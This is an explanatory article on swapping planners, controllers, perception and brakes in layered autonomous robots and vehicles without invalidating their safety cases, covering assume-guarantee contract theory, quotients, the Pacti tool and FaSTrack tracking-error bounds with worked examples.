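# Replacing components in layered autonomous systems while keeping the safety case valid

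## Layered autonomous systems and what it means to replace a level

A layered autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, drone or delivery robot, whose control software runs in levels. The top level decides what the machine should do next, a middle level plans a path, and the bottom level drives the motors to follow it. Each level passes goals or commands to the one below. The pattern is old and common. The Apollo missions used a version in which guidance chose a trajectory, navigation estimated the spacecraft's position and motion, and control worked the actuators. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) finds similar arrangements in power grids, the internet and even bacteria.

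Engineers like levels partly because a team can work on one and leave the rest alone. Suppose a company wants to put a better path planner into a robot that already has permission to operate. Part of the robot's safety case, the written argument that the whole robot is safe, concerns the old planner. The company would like to test the new planner, show that it fits, and keep the rest of the argument unchanged. Sometimes it can, but sometimes the new planner changes how the other parts behave in ways nobody checked, and the old argument no longer describes the robot in use.

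### From a delivery order to the wheels

One example of a layered autonomous system is a four-wheeled robot that has to carry a parcel across a university campus. Several groups have built similar robots, and their designs are enough alike that we can trace one command from the top layer to the bottom.

The mission planner receives the order as a place or a list of places. In the delivery robot of *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section, the top level keeps a list of named locations, looks up the coordinates of the next one and sends them to the level below with a time limit. Its world model is little more than that list. It acts again only when the robot has arrived or run out of time, which on a campus might mean once every few minutes. A real system can also trigger other actions on arrival. The robot in *Towards Autonomous and Safe Last-mile Deliveries with AI-augmented Self-driving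 Delivery Robots* (2023) follows a sequence of stops from a route optimizer and unloads its parcel automatically at each one.

The motion planner usually has two parts. A global planner draws a route on a map of fixed obstacles that the operators made in advance. One open-source navigation package recomputes this route every 3 seconds, according to Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses*. A local planner then bends the route around people and parked bicycles, using a smaller map updated with live laser scanner readings. The survey *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the local planner needs a more accurate picture than the global planner because its output directly moves the robot. It also has to run faster. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 20 updates a second as the normal range, and the planner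 it presents produces paths that reach 4 seconds ahead. To run this fast, planners typically treat the robot as something much simpler than it is, such as a point that can take any velocity.

Below the planner, a controller turns the path into a forward speed and a turning rate, and a motor loop turns those into power at the wheels. *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose motor loop runs on its own chip. The loop has no map. It only compares the commanded wheel speed with the speed measured by sensors on the motors, and adjusts the power to close the gap. Matni and colleagues write that loops of this kind can run more than a thousand times a second.

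Sensor data travels the other way and loses detail as it goes. The motor loop uses raw wheel speeds. The planners use an estimate of the robot's position, which software assembles from the laser scanner, motion sensors and satellite positioning. The mission planner may receive only whether the robot has arrived.

Gamar and colleagues' design also shows that a boundary between levels can hide requirements for a replacement. If the motor chip receives no valid command for 200 milliseconds, it cuts the motors. At its top speed of 3 meters per second, the robot travels 60 centimeters in that time. The cutoff seems a reasonable safeguard, but it also requires any planner above it to send valid commands less than 200 milliseconds apart. A replacement planner that sent valid commands every 250 milliseconds would make the robot stop and start four times a second. Their paper also describes the serial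 link between the two computers once as carrying commands down with no direct feedback, and once as carrying sensor data too. Anyone replacing the planner would need to find out which description is correct.

### Where the levels came from

One root of the design is the Real-time Control System of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *RCS*, Albus and Barbera trace the system to a theoretical model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates fine movement, and to the control of laboratory robot arms. NIST later extended it to military ground vehicles. In these vehicles, the lowest level planned a twentieth of a second ahead and the level for the whole vehicle planned about a minute ahead, each with a world model of matching detail.

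The main rival view came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. At the time, most mobile robots ran a chain of steps in which they sensed, built a model of the world, planned, and acted. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) objected that a builder needs every link before the robot can run at all. He also described the replacement problem, which is that a later change to one piece must either leave its interfaces to the neighboring pieces alone or change those neighbors too.

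Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides the robot's control system by behavior. The lowest layer avoids collisions, the next wanders, and the next explores. Engineers finish and debug the lowest layer, then never alter it. A higher layer overrides signals inside the layers below, which otherwise keep running as before. This scheme works well for adding layers but proved poorly suited to replacing them. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) quotes Hartley's 1991 critique that, because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, even a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller.

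The compromise kept Brooks's fast reactions but no longer had higher layers override lower ones. Gat describes two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead, and reports that both ran dozens of trials without failing. Around 1991 three groups, including Gat's, separately arrived at nearly the same three-layer design: a controller that reacts, a slow planner that deliberates, and a sequencer between them that chooses which behavior the controller runs. According to Gat, there are three layers because the controller keeps almost no memory, the sequencer remembers the past, and the planner predicts the future.

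Matni and colleagues describe a modern version with slightly different layers (decision making, trajectory planning and feedback control). Its layers also interact only through defined interfaces, which is the feature that matters for replacement. They consider layered control arguably the only practical way to run a robot, but say there is very little analysis of whole layered systems because control theorists usually study one layer at a time rigorously.

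### Four kinds of replacement

Replacement means putting a different component, either a whole level or part of one, in the same position. Engineers do this in at least four ways, which raise different concerns.

- **A new version** comes from the same supplier, who can normally say what changed. The worry is mostly about side effects of the intended change, such as a planner that finds shorter paths and takes longer to do it.
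- **Another supplier's product** may match the interface and share nothing else. The developers of the 2023 delivery robot tried several local planners in the same position before choosing one, and warn that the default settings may need careful tuning to meet a given tolerance for risk.
- **A retrained model** has the same code and the same interface as before, with different numbers inside. Gamar and colleagues send data from their robot to the cloud and periodically retrain its perception models there. An engineer can't read the difference between two sets of weights the way they'd read a change to a program, so the evidence has to come from testing or from analysis of the new network.
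- **A switch during operation** happens while the machine is moving. Gat's sequencer does this constantly, picking one behavior after another from a library. Both behaviors may be fine on their own, but the moment of the change needs attention too: the robot might be in mid-turn, at a speed from which the incoming behavior can't recover.

Peng and colleagues give an unusually clear example of the first two kinds. Their planner proposes a set of numbered paths, and a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text) looks at a camera picture with the paths drawn on it and picks a number. They describe the planner and the model as "independently swappable", which is true of the interface. They tested nine models from the Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen families on recorded scenes chosen to be difficult. The best model picked paths that lay on average 1.16 meters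 from the path a human operator had driven, and the worst 2.27 meters. The planner's own first choice, used without a model, averaged 1.64 meters, and three of the nine models did worse than that. Median response times ranged from 1.7 to 22 seconds. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3 Flash reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.16 meters but cut the response time from 13.2 to 8.1 seconds. All nine models were compatible with the interface, but that compatibility evidently does very little to determine what the robot will do.

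### A safe system and a valid argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) stress that test reports alone aren't enough for automated vehicles. Someone has to explain how the reports support the conclusion that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and address how well the assumptions hold once it is in use.

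In a safety case for a hypothetical delivery robot, the claim might be that the robot never comes within 30 centimeters of a person standing on the sidewalk. The argument is that the planner keeps its paths at least 50 centimeters from anyone standing there and the controller keeps the robot within 20 centimeters of the path, which leaves at least 30 centimeters. The evidence is separate tests of the planner and the controller. The assumptions include dry pavement, a top speed of 1.5 meters per second, and a perception system that detects everyone.

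The controller's part of this argument is a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The controller assumes dry pavement, a speed of at most 1.5 meters per second and paths without very sharp turns, and it guarantees to stay within 20 centimeters. Compositional verification means proving the 30-centimeter claim from the two components' separately proven guarantees, without re-examining either component. This makes it seem possible to replace a component with little new verification work. A new controller that stays within 15 centimeters under the same assumptions can replace the old one, and the subtraction still works. A controller that stays within 10 centimeters, but only at speeds up to 1 meter per second, is more accurate, but the old argument doesn't cover it because that argument allows speeds up to 1.5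 meters per second. There is an algebra of contracts for working out such cases.

So a replacement raises two questions, whether the system stays safe and whether the argument that it is safe stays valid. The answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no, though people tend to treat them as the same question.

Suppose Gamar and colleagues' sidewalk robot had a safety case that cited a test report on its pedestrian detector, and the next round of retraining produced a detector that misses fewer people, with nothing else getting worse. The robot with the new detector is at least as safe as before, but the report describes the old network. The safety case is therefore invalid until someone repeats the tests or shows why the old results still apply.

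The opposite case is more dangerous, and Peng and colleagues' field tests contain a real one. They reason that the planner has already checked every candidate path for collisions, so any choice the model makes is "safe by construction". On that reasoning it shouldn't matter who does the choosing. But the planner picks instantly, and the model's answer took 1.5 to 3 seconds to come back over a mobile network. When the robot simply drove the path the model had chosen, a human had to take over 8.15 times per 100 meters, against 3.49 when the planner chose for itself. The path may have been clear when the planner drew it, and people had moved since. (Counted per minute the gap is much smaller, 1.19 against 0.99, since the robot covered only about half as much ground in the same time.)

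The researchers expected this and ran the arrangement as a baseline. Their own method has the planner draw fresh paths at every step and uses the model's aging answer only to nudge the choice among them. The best variant reduced takeovers to 0.87 per 100 meters. Still, the sentence about safety by construction fits the bad arrangement as well as the good one. It is also weak because the planner is a learned component. Its makers trained it to avoid obstacles, but training does not check that the paths it produces avoid them. In one scene from the field tests, the model's written explanation described four of the candidate paths as heading toward a pedestrian directly in front of the robot.

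### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every possible run, including those nobody would think to test, but only for a mathematical model of the machine. Matni and colleagues, for example, prove that a very simple controller will bring a robot's tracking error to zero, assuming that the robot can push itself in every direction in which it can move and that the equations contain no noise or modeling error. A wheeled robot can't push itself sideways, so the proof doesn't cover it. When a component is replaced, theory can establish which properties of the new one would be enough to preserve a guarantee, but whether a particular component has those properties must be established separately.

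Experiments test the actual component under chosen conditions. They are good at exposing false assumptions but can't show that none remain. Simulation gives weaker evidence than experiments. Peng and colleagues' simulator replaced the vision-language model with a program that always picked the best path but answered late, which isolates the effect of delay and leaves out every other way a model can fail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study of a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

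The record of deployed systems includes rare events that no test program is long enough to capture, along with wear, bad weather and careless maintenance. But causes are hard to identify from this record, because operators often change several things at once, and an accident after an update may be unrelated to it. A year without accidents is also weak evidence of safety if the dangerous situation never came up.

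Industrial trials, in which a company updates a real safety case for a real change, mainly provide evidence about the safety argument. They can show how many claims the engineers had to reopen, what the work cost and whether an assessor accepted the result. They provide weaker evidence about the machine itself, since an assessor can accept a bad argument.

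## Theory: when a replacement preserves the system's guarantee

The contract for the delivery robot's controller, which had to stay within 20 centimeters of its path on dry pavement, was short enough to compare with a replacement's by eye. Contracts for real components have many more clauses, and different companies may write them, so engineers need an exact rule for when one contract can replace another. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brings together the main versions of the theory that supplies this rule. Benveniste and colleagues think the theory may be most useful in practice because it makes people write their assumptions down. An engineer working on one level usually relies on properties of the levels around it, and nobody can check those assumptions if they aren't written down.

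### Contracts as sets of behaviors

A behavior is one complete history of everything the engineers chose to model. For the delivery robot, it could be a record of the speed, the state of the pavement, the planned path and the robot's distance from that path at every moment of one trip. The theory treats a component as the set of all behaviors that can occur when the component is present. When two components run together, only the behaviors in both sets can occur, so combining components means taking the intersection of their sets.

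A contract is a pair of sets (A, G). A contains the behaviors in which the surroundings are as the component assumes, and G contains those in which the component does what it should. Under the definitions in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023), a component M satisfies the contract if every behavior that M allows and that lies in A also lies in G. In symbols:

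M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Here ∩ means intersection, ∪ means union, ⊆ means "lies inside", and ¬A is everything outside A. A behavior violates the contract only if the assumptions hold and the robot still strays more than 20 centimeters, so the controller can do anything on wet pavement. Adding the behaviors in ¬A to G from the start makes the contract "saturated" and shortens the condition for satisfying it to M ⊆ G. All the contracts below are saturated.

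One contract (A′, G′) refines another (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that it covers at least the same surroundings and guarantees at least as much. The 15-centimeter controller's contract refines the old contract. The slower 10-centimeter controller's contract fails the first condition, because trips at speeds between 1 and 1.5 meters per second are in A but not in A′.

Composition gives the contract of two components working together. If their contracts are C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂), the combined contract is:

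C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption starts as both components' assumptions, and the second term loosens it because each component may supply something the other needs. For example, the controller assumes paths without very sharp turns, and if the planner guarantees such paths, the outside world doesn't have to. Incer and colleagues trace the principle to the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. The combined contract is the strictest one for which any two components that satisfy their own contracts satisfy it together, and for which each component, along with the outside world, provides the surroundings that the other assumes.

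### The replacement result

Suppose engineers have shown that C₁ ⊗ C₂ refines the system's contract C = (A, G). Component M₁ satisfies C₁, and its neighbor M₂ satisfies C₂. If the engineers replace M₁ with a component N that also satisfies C₁, then N and M₂ together satisfy C, so every system guarantee that followed from C₁ still holds.

N and M₂ satisfy their contracts, so N ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, and therefore N ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂. The combined contract refines C, so G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ G. It follows that N ∩ M₂ ⊆ G, which means that N ∩ M₂ satisfies C. The proof doesn't use the old component M₁, so nobody has to compare N with it.

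The neighbor's assumptions also still hold. By refinement, every behavior in A is in (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂. If N allows a behavior in A, that behavior can't be in ¬G₁, so it is either in A₂ or outside G₂. By saturation, everything outside G₂ is in A₂, so the behavior is in A₂ in both cases.

A supplier will often deliver N with its own contract. If that contract refines C₁, then N satisfies C₁ and the proof still holds. Incer and colleagues also state the more general property that refining one contract in a composition refines the whole composition. An engineer can therefore apply the result repeatedly, from a part to a level and from a level to the whole robot.

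The mathematics is easy, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting its conditions. The result covers only guarantees that someone derived from the contract. For example, the old controller's contract might allow it to stray 20 centimeters, though it never strayed more than 8. After watching it for a year, the operators approved a route through a narrow gate. A new controller that strays 18 centimeters would satisfy the contract but hit the gatepost. The result also covers only what the behaviors record, so it can't rule out interactions outside the interface, such as two programs competing for the same processor.

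When components are treated as sets of behaviors, a component with no behaviors satisfies every contract, because the empty set is a subset of every set. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a machine-checked version of the definitions, calls such a component non-implementable. An engineer can easily model one by accident, for example by writing contradictory equations for a new brake, and that model will pass any check of this kind. It's worth confirming that a model allows at least one behavior before checking it against a contract.

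### A car that has to stop in 45 meters

Consider a car that travels at 15 meters per second and detects obstacles 45 meters ahead. Its perception system takes 0.3 seconds to issue a brake command, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, and the car then slows at 5 meters per second squared. The stopping distance is:

15 × (perception delay + brake delay) + 15² / (2 × deceleration)

For the original car this is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 meters, which leaves 15 meters to spare. One team proposes a more capable perception system that takes 1.0 second. Another proposes cheaper brakes that decelerate the car at only 3.5 meters per second squared.

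| Perception delay | Deceleration | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 18.0 m | 22.5 m | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 3.5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 32.1 m | 39.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 3.5 m/s² | 18.0 m | 32.1 m | 50.1 m |

If each team tests its own part in an otherwise original car, the car stops more than 4 meters short of the obstacle. Both test reports would be correct, but a car with both parts reaches the obstacle at 6 meters per second, or about 22 kilometers per hour.

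Contracts set at the original values prevent this. Perception must respond within 0.3 seconds and the brakes must deliver 5 meters per second squared. Neither new part satisfies its contract, so the car keeps its original parts. This is safe, but it rules out the two cars with only one new part, which would have stopped in time. Neither contract accounts for the 15 spare meters, so neither team can use them.

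### The quotient: the least a new component must do

The old contract is sufficient for a replacement, but the braking example shows that it can demand more than the system needs. Engineers would often rather know the least demanding contract that still works, given the system's requirement and the parts they intend to keep. That contract is the quotient. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues (2018), in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, gave the first general formula for it. They note that car manufacturers usually keep most components from one design to the next and change as few as possible, which is the situation the quotient suits. For a system contract C = (A, G) and a neighbor with contract C₂ = (A₂, G₂), it is:

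C / C₂ = (A ∩ G₂, (G ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₂))

The new component may assume that the system's surroundings are as expected (A) and that the neighbor meets its guarantee (G₂). Under those conditions, it must ensure the system's guarantee (G) and the neighbor's assumptions (A₂). The quotient's last term only saturates the contract. Íncer Romeo and colleagues prove that a contract works alongside C₂ exactly when it refines this quotient, so no looser requirement is sufficient.

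The quotient must include the neighbor's assumptions, which people tend to leave out. A neighbor whose assumptions fail no longer has to guarantee anything, and the system's proof depends on that guarantee. Suppose the car's brakes overheat if they make more than one emergency stop a minute, so their contract assumes that this never happens. The system's requirement is that the car stop within 45 meters, and it sets no limit on false alarms. A new perception system could respond within 0.3 seconds every time and still overheat the brakes by triggering a stop for every shadow. The quotient for perception therefore includes the limit of one emergency stop a minute, even if the perception team doesn't know about it. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applied the same idea to a warehouse robot whose perception is accurate only while the robot turns slowly.

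The quotient can also turn a requirement on the distance between two cars into a requirement on network delay. In an example from Íncer Romeo and colleagues, a car follows another at a chosen distance. The system must keep the gap within certain limits, and the existing controller holds the chosen distance to within a tolerance that depends partly on how well the car knows the state of the car ahead. After some simplification by hand, the quotient becomes an upper limit on that tolerance. One way to meet this limit is to use a wireless link that delivers the other car's measurements quickly enough.

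In the braking example, perception can take up to 1.3 seconds with the original brakes, and the brakes can be as weak as 3 meters per second squared with the original perception. Both proposed parts meet these limits easily, yet the car with both of them crashes. Each quotient is correct on its own, but it gives all 15 spare meters to one component, so it holds only if the other component keeps its original contract. A car with both components at their limits would need 60 meters to stop.

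So engineers have to recalculate after each change they accept. Installing the 1.0-second perception system and updating its contract to match uses 10.5 of the spare meters. With the remaining 4.5 meters, the brakes must deliver at least about 4.2 meters per second squared, so the 3.5 brakes are too weak. If the weaker brakes are installed first, they use 9.6 meters, and perception then has to respond within about 0.66 seconds.

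The alternative is to divide the spare distance before anyone starts work. The engineer responsible for the whole car might write new contracts of 1.0 second for perception and 4.2 meters per second squared for the brakes, which give a stopping distance of 44.8 meters. The evidence about the existing brakes remains valid because their old contract refines the new one. Tests that showed 5 meters per second squared also show 4.2. Only the sum in the argument needs redoing. But somebody needs authority over both contracts, which may be hard to arrange when the parts come from competing suppliers. The engineer also has good reason to keep some of the 15 spare meters, since they were the car's only protection against worn tires, wet leaves and everything else missing from the formula.

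### When each component relies on the other

In the braking example, information runs one way, from perception to brakes. Layered robots usually contain loops. Suppose the delivery robot's controller stays close to the path if the path has no sharp turns, and the planner avoids sharp turns if the robot is close to its previous path, since otherwise the new path has to swerve to get back. Each component supplies what the other assumes, but this doesn't by itself prove that both guarantees hold, because the reasoning is circular.

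This reasoning is invalid. Suppose the robot is far from the path and the path swerves. Both components' assumptions are then false, so both satisfy their contracts while the robot drives into a hedge. Applying the composition formula to these two contracts correctly gives the guarantee "both properties hold or neither does", under the assumption that at least one of them holds. Nobody outside the robot can make that assumption true, so the composition doesn't refine a system contract that assumes only dry pavement. The argument is missing a step that establishes that at least one of the properties holds.

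The usual repair is induction over time. The engineers rewrite the guarantees so that each refers to particular moments:

- If every path so far has been free of sharp turns, the robot will be close to its path at the next step.
- If the robot has been close to its path at every step so far, the next path will be free of sharp turns.
- At the start, the robot is on a path without sharp turns.

Both properties hold at the start, and if they hold up to any step, they hold at the next one, so they always hold. If either property ever failed, there would be a first failure. Both properties held before it, so whichever component failed did so while its assumption was true, which breaks its contract. The argument requires at least one of the two components to guarantee its property at the next step when its assumption has held only up to the current one. If the path at this instant depends on the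 robot's position at the same instant, and the position also depends on the path, both properties can fail at once without either component breaking its contract.

Looking for a first failure works only for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, because any violation of one occurs at a definite time. It doesn't work for properties which state that something good eventually happens. For example, two delivery robots might be on opposite sides of a narrow gate, each with the contract "if the other robot eventually goes through, so will I". If both wait forever, neither breaks its contract, so there is no first failure to find. One solution is to give one robot priority, so that its guarantee no longer depends on the other.

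Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) use this kind of induction in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* for networks of linear subsystems that all disturb one another. Each subsystem has a set of permitted states for each time step. The contracts fit together if, whenever every subsystem is inside its set at one step, every subsystem is inside its set at the next step under any permitted disturbance. The sizes of the sets are adjustable, and Ghasemi and colleagues prove that the combinations of sizes that fit together form a convex set, so a computer can start from a bad combination and improve it step by step without getting stuck at a wrong answer. Each subsystem solves its own small problem and returns how much a change in the contracts would help.

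In effect, this automates the division of spare margin done by hand in the braking example, and it works for components that depend on each other in a loop. It's less helpful for replacing one component and leaving the rest alone, because the method designs the controllers along with the contracts, so neighboring components may need new controllers too.

### What current tools can compute

The formulas for composition and quotient are short, but applying them to real contracts produces long expressions full of unwanted variables. For example, the contract for the whole braking system should relate the obstacle's distance to the stopping distance without mentioning when the brake command crossed an internal cable. Most of the work in a contract tool goes into removing such variables without losing the information they carry.

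Pacti is an open-source tool that does this. Its contracts list each component's inputs and outputs, and the first version required every assumption and guarantee to be a linear inequality (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, *Pacti*, 2023). *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) still describes the tool in those terms. The composition that Pacti computes may be looser than the exact one, and the quotient may be stricter. Both errors are safe, because a looser description of the system is still true and a component that meets a stricter requirement will still work. However, Pacti may rule out a replacement that would have been fine. It also rejects loops in which each component's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so it can't handle the planner and controller above in a single calculation.

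The braking example shows how restrictive linear inequalities are. At a fixed speed of 15 meters per second, the formula is linear in the delays but not in the deceleration, which is in the denominator. An engineer can avoid this problem by writing the brakes' contract in terms of braking distance instead of deceleration. If the speed also varies, the formula multiplies speed by delay and squares the speed, so linear inequalities can no longer express it exactly.

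A bigger limitation is that these contracts have no built-in way to express time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract has clauses about what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what keeps recurring. Older tools for temporal contracts, such as AGREE and OCRA, check component contracts that engineers have already written. Narter and colleagues know of no earlier tool that calculates the temporal contract of a missing component in terms of its own inputs and outputs.

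The main example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor commands a speed based on the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within half a meter per second. Composing the two contracts in Pacti revealed a condition that neither contract stated. With an obstacle between 15 and 20 meters away and no warning active, the supervisor could command less than 2 meters per second, but the vehicle's contract assumed a command of at least 2 whenever the vehicle was in its moving mode. The two components are therefore compatible only if the warning-free state never occurs with an obstacle closer than 20 meters, which an integration test could easily miss.

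Pacti also computed the quotient, which is the requirement any replacement supervisor must meet. One clause limits the commanded speed, in meters per second, to the obstacle's distance in meters minus 1.5. This keeps 1 meter of clearance over the next second, even with the vehicle's error of 0.5 meters per second. The existing supervisor met the full requirement. Computing the quotient and the contract for the complete system took less than a second. However, most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, and the vehicle model is very simple.

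Larger problems can take much longer. In one family of tests with true-or-false variables, removing two variables took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. With real-valued variables and linear inequalities, removing up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. In random tests, Narter and colleagues found no unsound result, but when the method had to err toward a stricter formula, it found the exact one in only 35 percent of the nontrivial problems. Passing the tool's refinement check proves refinement, but failing it is inconclusive, so an engineer whose replacement fails should probably look for a better proof before rejecting the component.

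Control theorists have taken another route. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) argue that even a tiny change to one component normally forces engineers to repeat the whole verification. Their tests use linear programming, a fast standard method for problems made up of linear inequalities, and can show that a component satisfies a contract or that one contract refines another. The component must follow linear equations in discrete time steps, and each clause of the contract must be a linear inequality that links one step to the next. The proofs use induction over time.

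Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, then dealt with two components in a chain, where the first feeds the second. Under a mild technical condition, the two contracts together refine the system's contract exactly when three statements hold:

1. Whatever the system's surroundings may do, they meet the first component's assumptions.
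2. Those surroundings and the first component's guarantee together meet the second component's assumptions.
3. Those surroundings and both guarantees together imply the system's guarantee.

Because each clause links only neighboring time steps, checking the statements over two consecutive steps covers all time. The test is exact, so a failure means that the contracts don't fit, and the number of linear programs grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. However, the test applies only to chains, not to loops.

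Most of these calculations compare one contract with another. Someone still has to show that the new component satisfies its own contract, and the 2020 linear-programming test does this only for components that follow linear equations. A trained planner or pedestrian detector doesn't, so its developers need another way to show that it meets its contract.

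## Theory: guarantees between a planner and the controller below it

The contract formulas combine two components by keeping only the behaviors that both allow. This works for a perception system and a set of brakes because both contracts can describe the same moments of the same trip. A planner and the controller below it usually describe different things. The planner's behavior might be a list of positions, one every tenth of a second, for a point that can change direction instantly, while the controller's is a continuous record of motor torques, speeds and headings. No list of positions is also a continuous record, so the two sets of behaviors don't overlap, and checking their empty intersection against a contract would prove nothing.

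Engineers therefore need a way to turn a statement about the dot into a statement about the machine. They usually do this by finding the tracking error bound, which is the greatest distance the machine can stray from the dot. In the delivery robot's safety case, this is 20 centimeters. Many robots already have a safety margin of this kind that somebody guessed, but there are methods for calculating one and proving that it holds.

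### How FaSTrack calculates the bound

One such method is FaSTrack, short for Fast and Safe Tracking (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017). It uses two models of the same machine. The tracking model is detailed and includes the limits of the motors and a bounded disturbance such as wind. The planning model is simple and omits the disturbance. In the paper's example, the tracking model describes a four-rotor drone with ten state variables for its position, velocity and tilt. The planning model is a point that can move at up to 0.5 meters per second along each of three axes and change velocity instantly.

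The calculation starts by subtracting one model from the other:

r = s − Qp

Here s is the drone's state, p is the point's position, and Q pads p with zeros so that it can be subtracted from s. The relative state r contains the drone's position relative to the point, along with the drone's own velocity and tilt. How r changes doesn't depend on where the drone is, so a single calculation done in advance covers every environment.

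The next step is a worst-case game. For each starting value of r, the computer works out how far apart the drone and the point could ever get if the point and the wind always made the worst possible move and the controller always made the best possible reply:

V(r) = the largest distance ever reached from r, under the worst point and wind and the best controller

Real planners don't try to escape from their own robots, but assuming that they do gives a bound that holds for every path.

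The tracking error bound is the smallest value of V. If a drone starts in a state with this value and its controller always makes the best reply, the drone never gets farther from the point than the bound. V(r) is the largest distance still to come, and it can't grow over time because the remaining future is always part of the earlier one. With wind of up to 0.1 meters per second along each axis, the drone's bound is 0.81 meters in each direction.

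In flight, the software enlarges every obstacle by 0.81 meters and the planner keeps the point outside the enlarged obstacles, so the drone can't reach the real ones. The controller looks up its best response in a stored table, which takes only a few milliseconds.

A very simple version of the game can be solved by hand. Suppose a robot on a straight track can accelerate at up to a, and the point can move at up to v and reverse instantly. When the point moves steadily at v, the robot has to match that speed or keep falling behind. If the point then reverses, the robot needs 2v/a seconds to match the new velocity, and its position relative to the point shifts by 2v²/a in that time. The best it can do is trail the point by v²/a, so that the shift leaves it v²/a away on the other side. The bound is therefore v²/a, which is 0.20 meters when v = 0.5 meters per second and a = 1.25 meters per second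 squared.

Realistic models need far more computation. In a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) calculated the bound for a car with five state variables, which took about 23 hours on a desktop computer. They put the method's limit at five variables. The ten-variable drone was feasible only because its equations split into a separate small problem for each axis. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) uses DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V for larger systems, but an approximate V needs its own check before the bound counts as proven.

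The game may also have no finite answer if the planning model is too agile for the machine to follow. In that case, Chen and colleagues calculate a bound that grows with time and is valid only up to a chosen horizon. Engineers can usually avoid this by choosing a less agile planning model.

### Why any planner with the same simple model can be substituted

The game already allows the point to make every move that the planning model permits, so the bound doesn't depend on how a planner chooses among those moves. Herbert and colleagues call their framework "agnostic to the planner" and list random search trees, model predictive control and neural networks as options. The planner's contract has three parts:

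- The point starts close enough to the machine for the bound to apply.
- The point moves only as the planning model allows.
- The point stays outside the enlarged obstacles.

A new planner that meets this contract can replace the old one without any new analysis of the controller.

This is stricter than requiring the same interface. A planner breaks the contract if it moves the point at 0.7 meters per second, or if it starts a new path away from the point's current position, because the point then jumps. Herbert and colleagues used a search tree that produces lines with no timing, so they had to add a step that moves the point along those lines at 0.5 meters per second.

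The proof supports substitution more than the experiments do. Herbert and colleagues tested one planner, in simulation. Chen and colleagues tested three, but each had its own pair of models, so neither group tested a second planner above an unchanged controller. But the proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously. The simulated drone's controller acted once every 100 milliseconds, and the point it tracks can move 5 centimeters along each axis in that time. Herbert and colleagues leave that problem to other methods.

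### A doorway that closes

Consider a round hospital robot with a radius of 0.30 meters. It can accelerate at 1.25 meters per second squared along each axis, and its planner moves the point at up to 0.5 meters per second along each axis, so the error bound is 0.20 meters. The robot has to pass through a doorway 1.1 meters wide. The point must stay 0.50 meters from each doorpost, which leaves a strip for the path that is this wide:

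1.1 − 2 × (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.10 meters

The hospital then installs a new controller that limits acceleration to 0.83 meters per second squared to reduce spills of medicine. The bound v²/a rises to 0.30 meters, and the width of the strip becomes 1.1 − 2 × (0.30 + 0.30) = −0.10 meters, so no safe path is left. If the engineers give the planner the new bound, it will look for another route or report that none exists, which is inconvenient but safe.

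If they don't, the planner will keep drawing paths through a 10-centimeter strip that should now be off limits. Even on a path through the exact middle of the doorway, the robot's edge could end up 0.60 meters from the center line, but the doorpost is only 0.55 meters from it. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the planner and the controller each work as designed. Tests could easily miss this, because the worst case requires the point to make the worst possible moves, and the hospital robot might pass through the doorway hundreds of times before it hit the post. In Chen and colleagues' car simulation, where neither the planner's moves nor the disturbance was chosen to maximize the error, the error stayed below 0.05 against a bound of 0.065.

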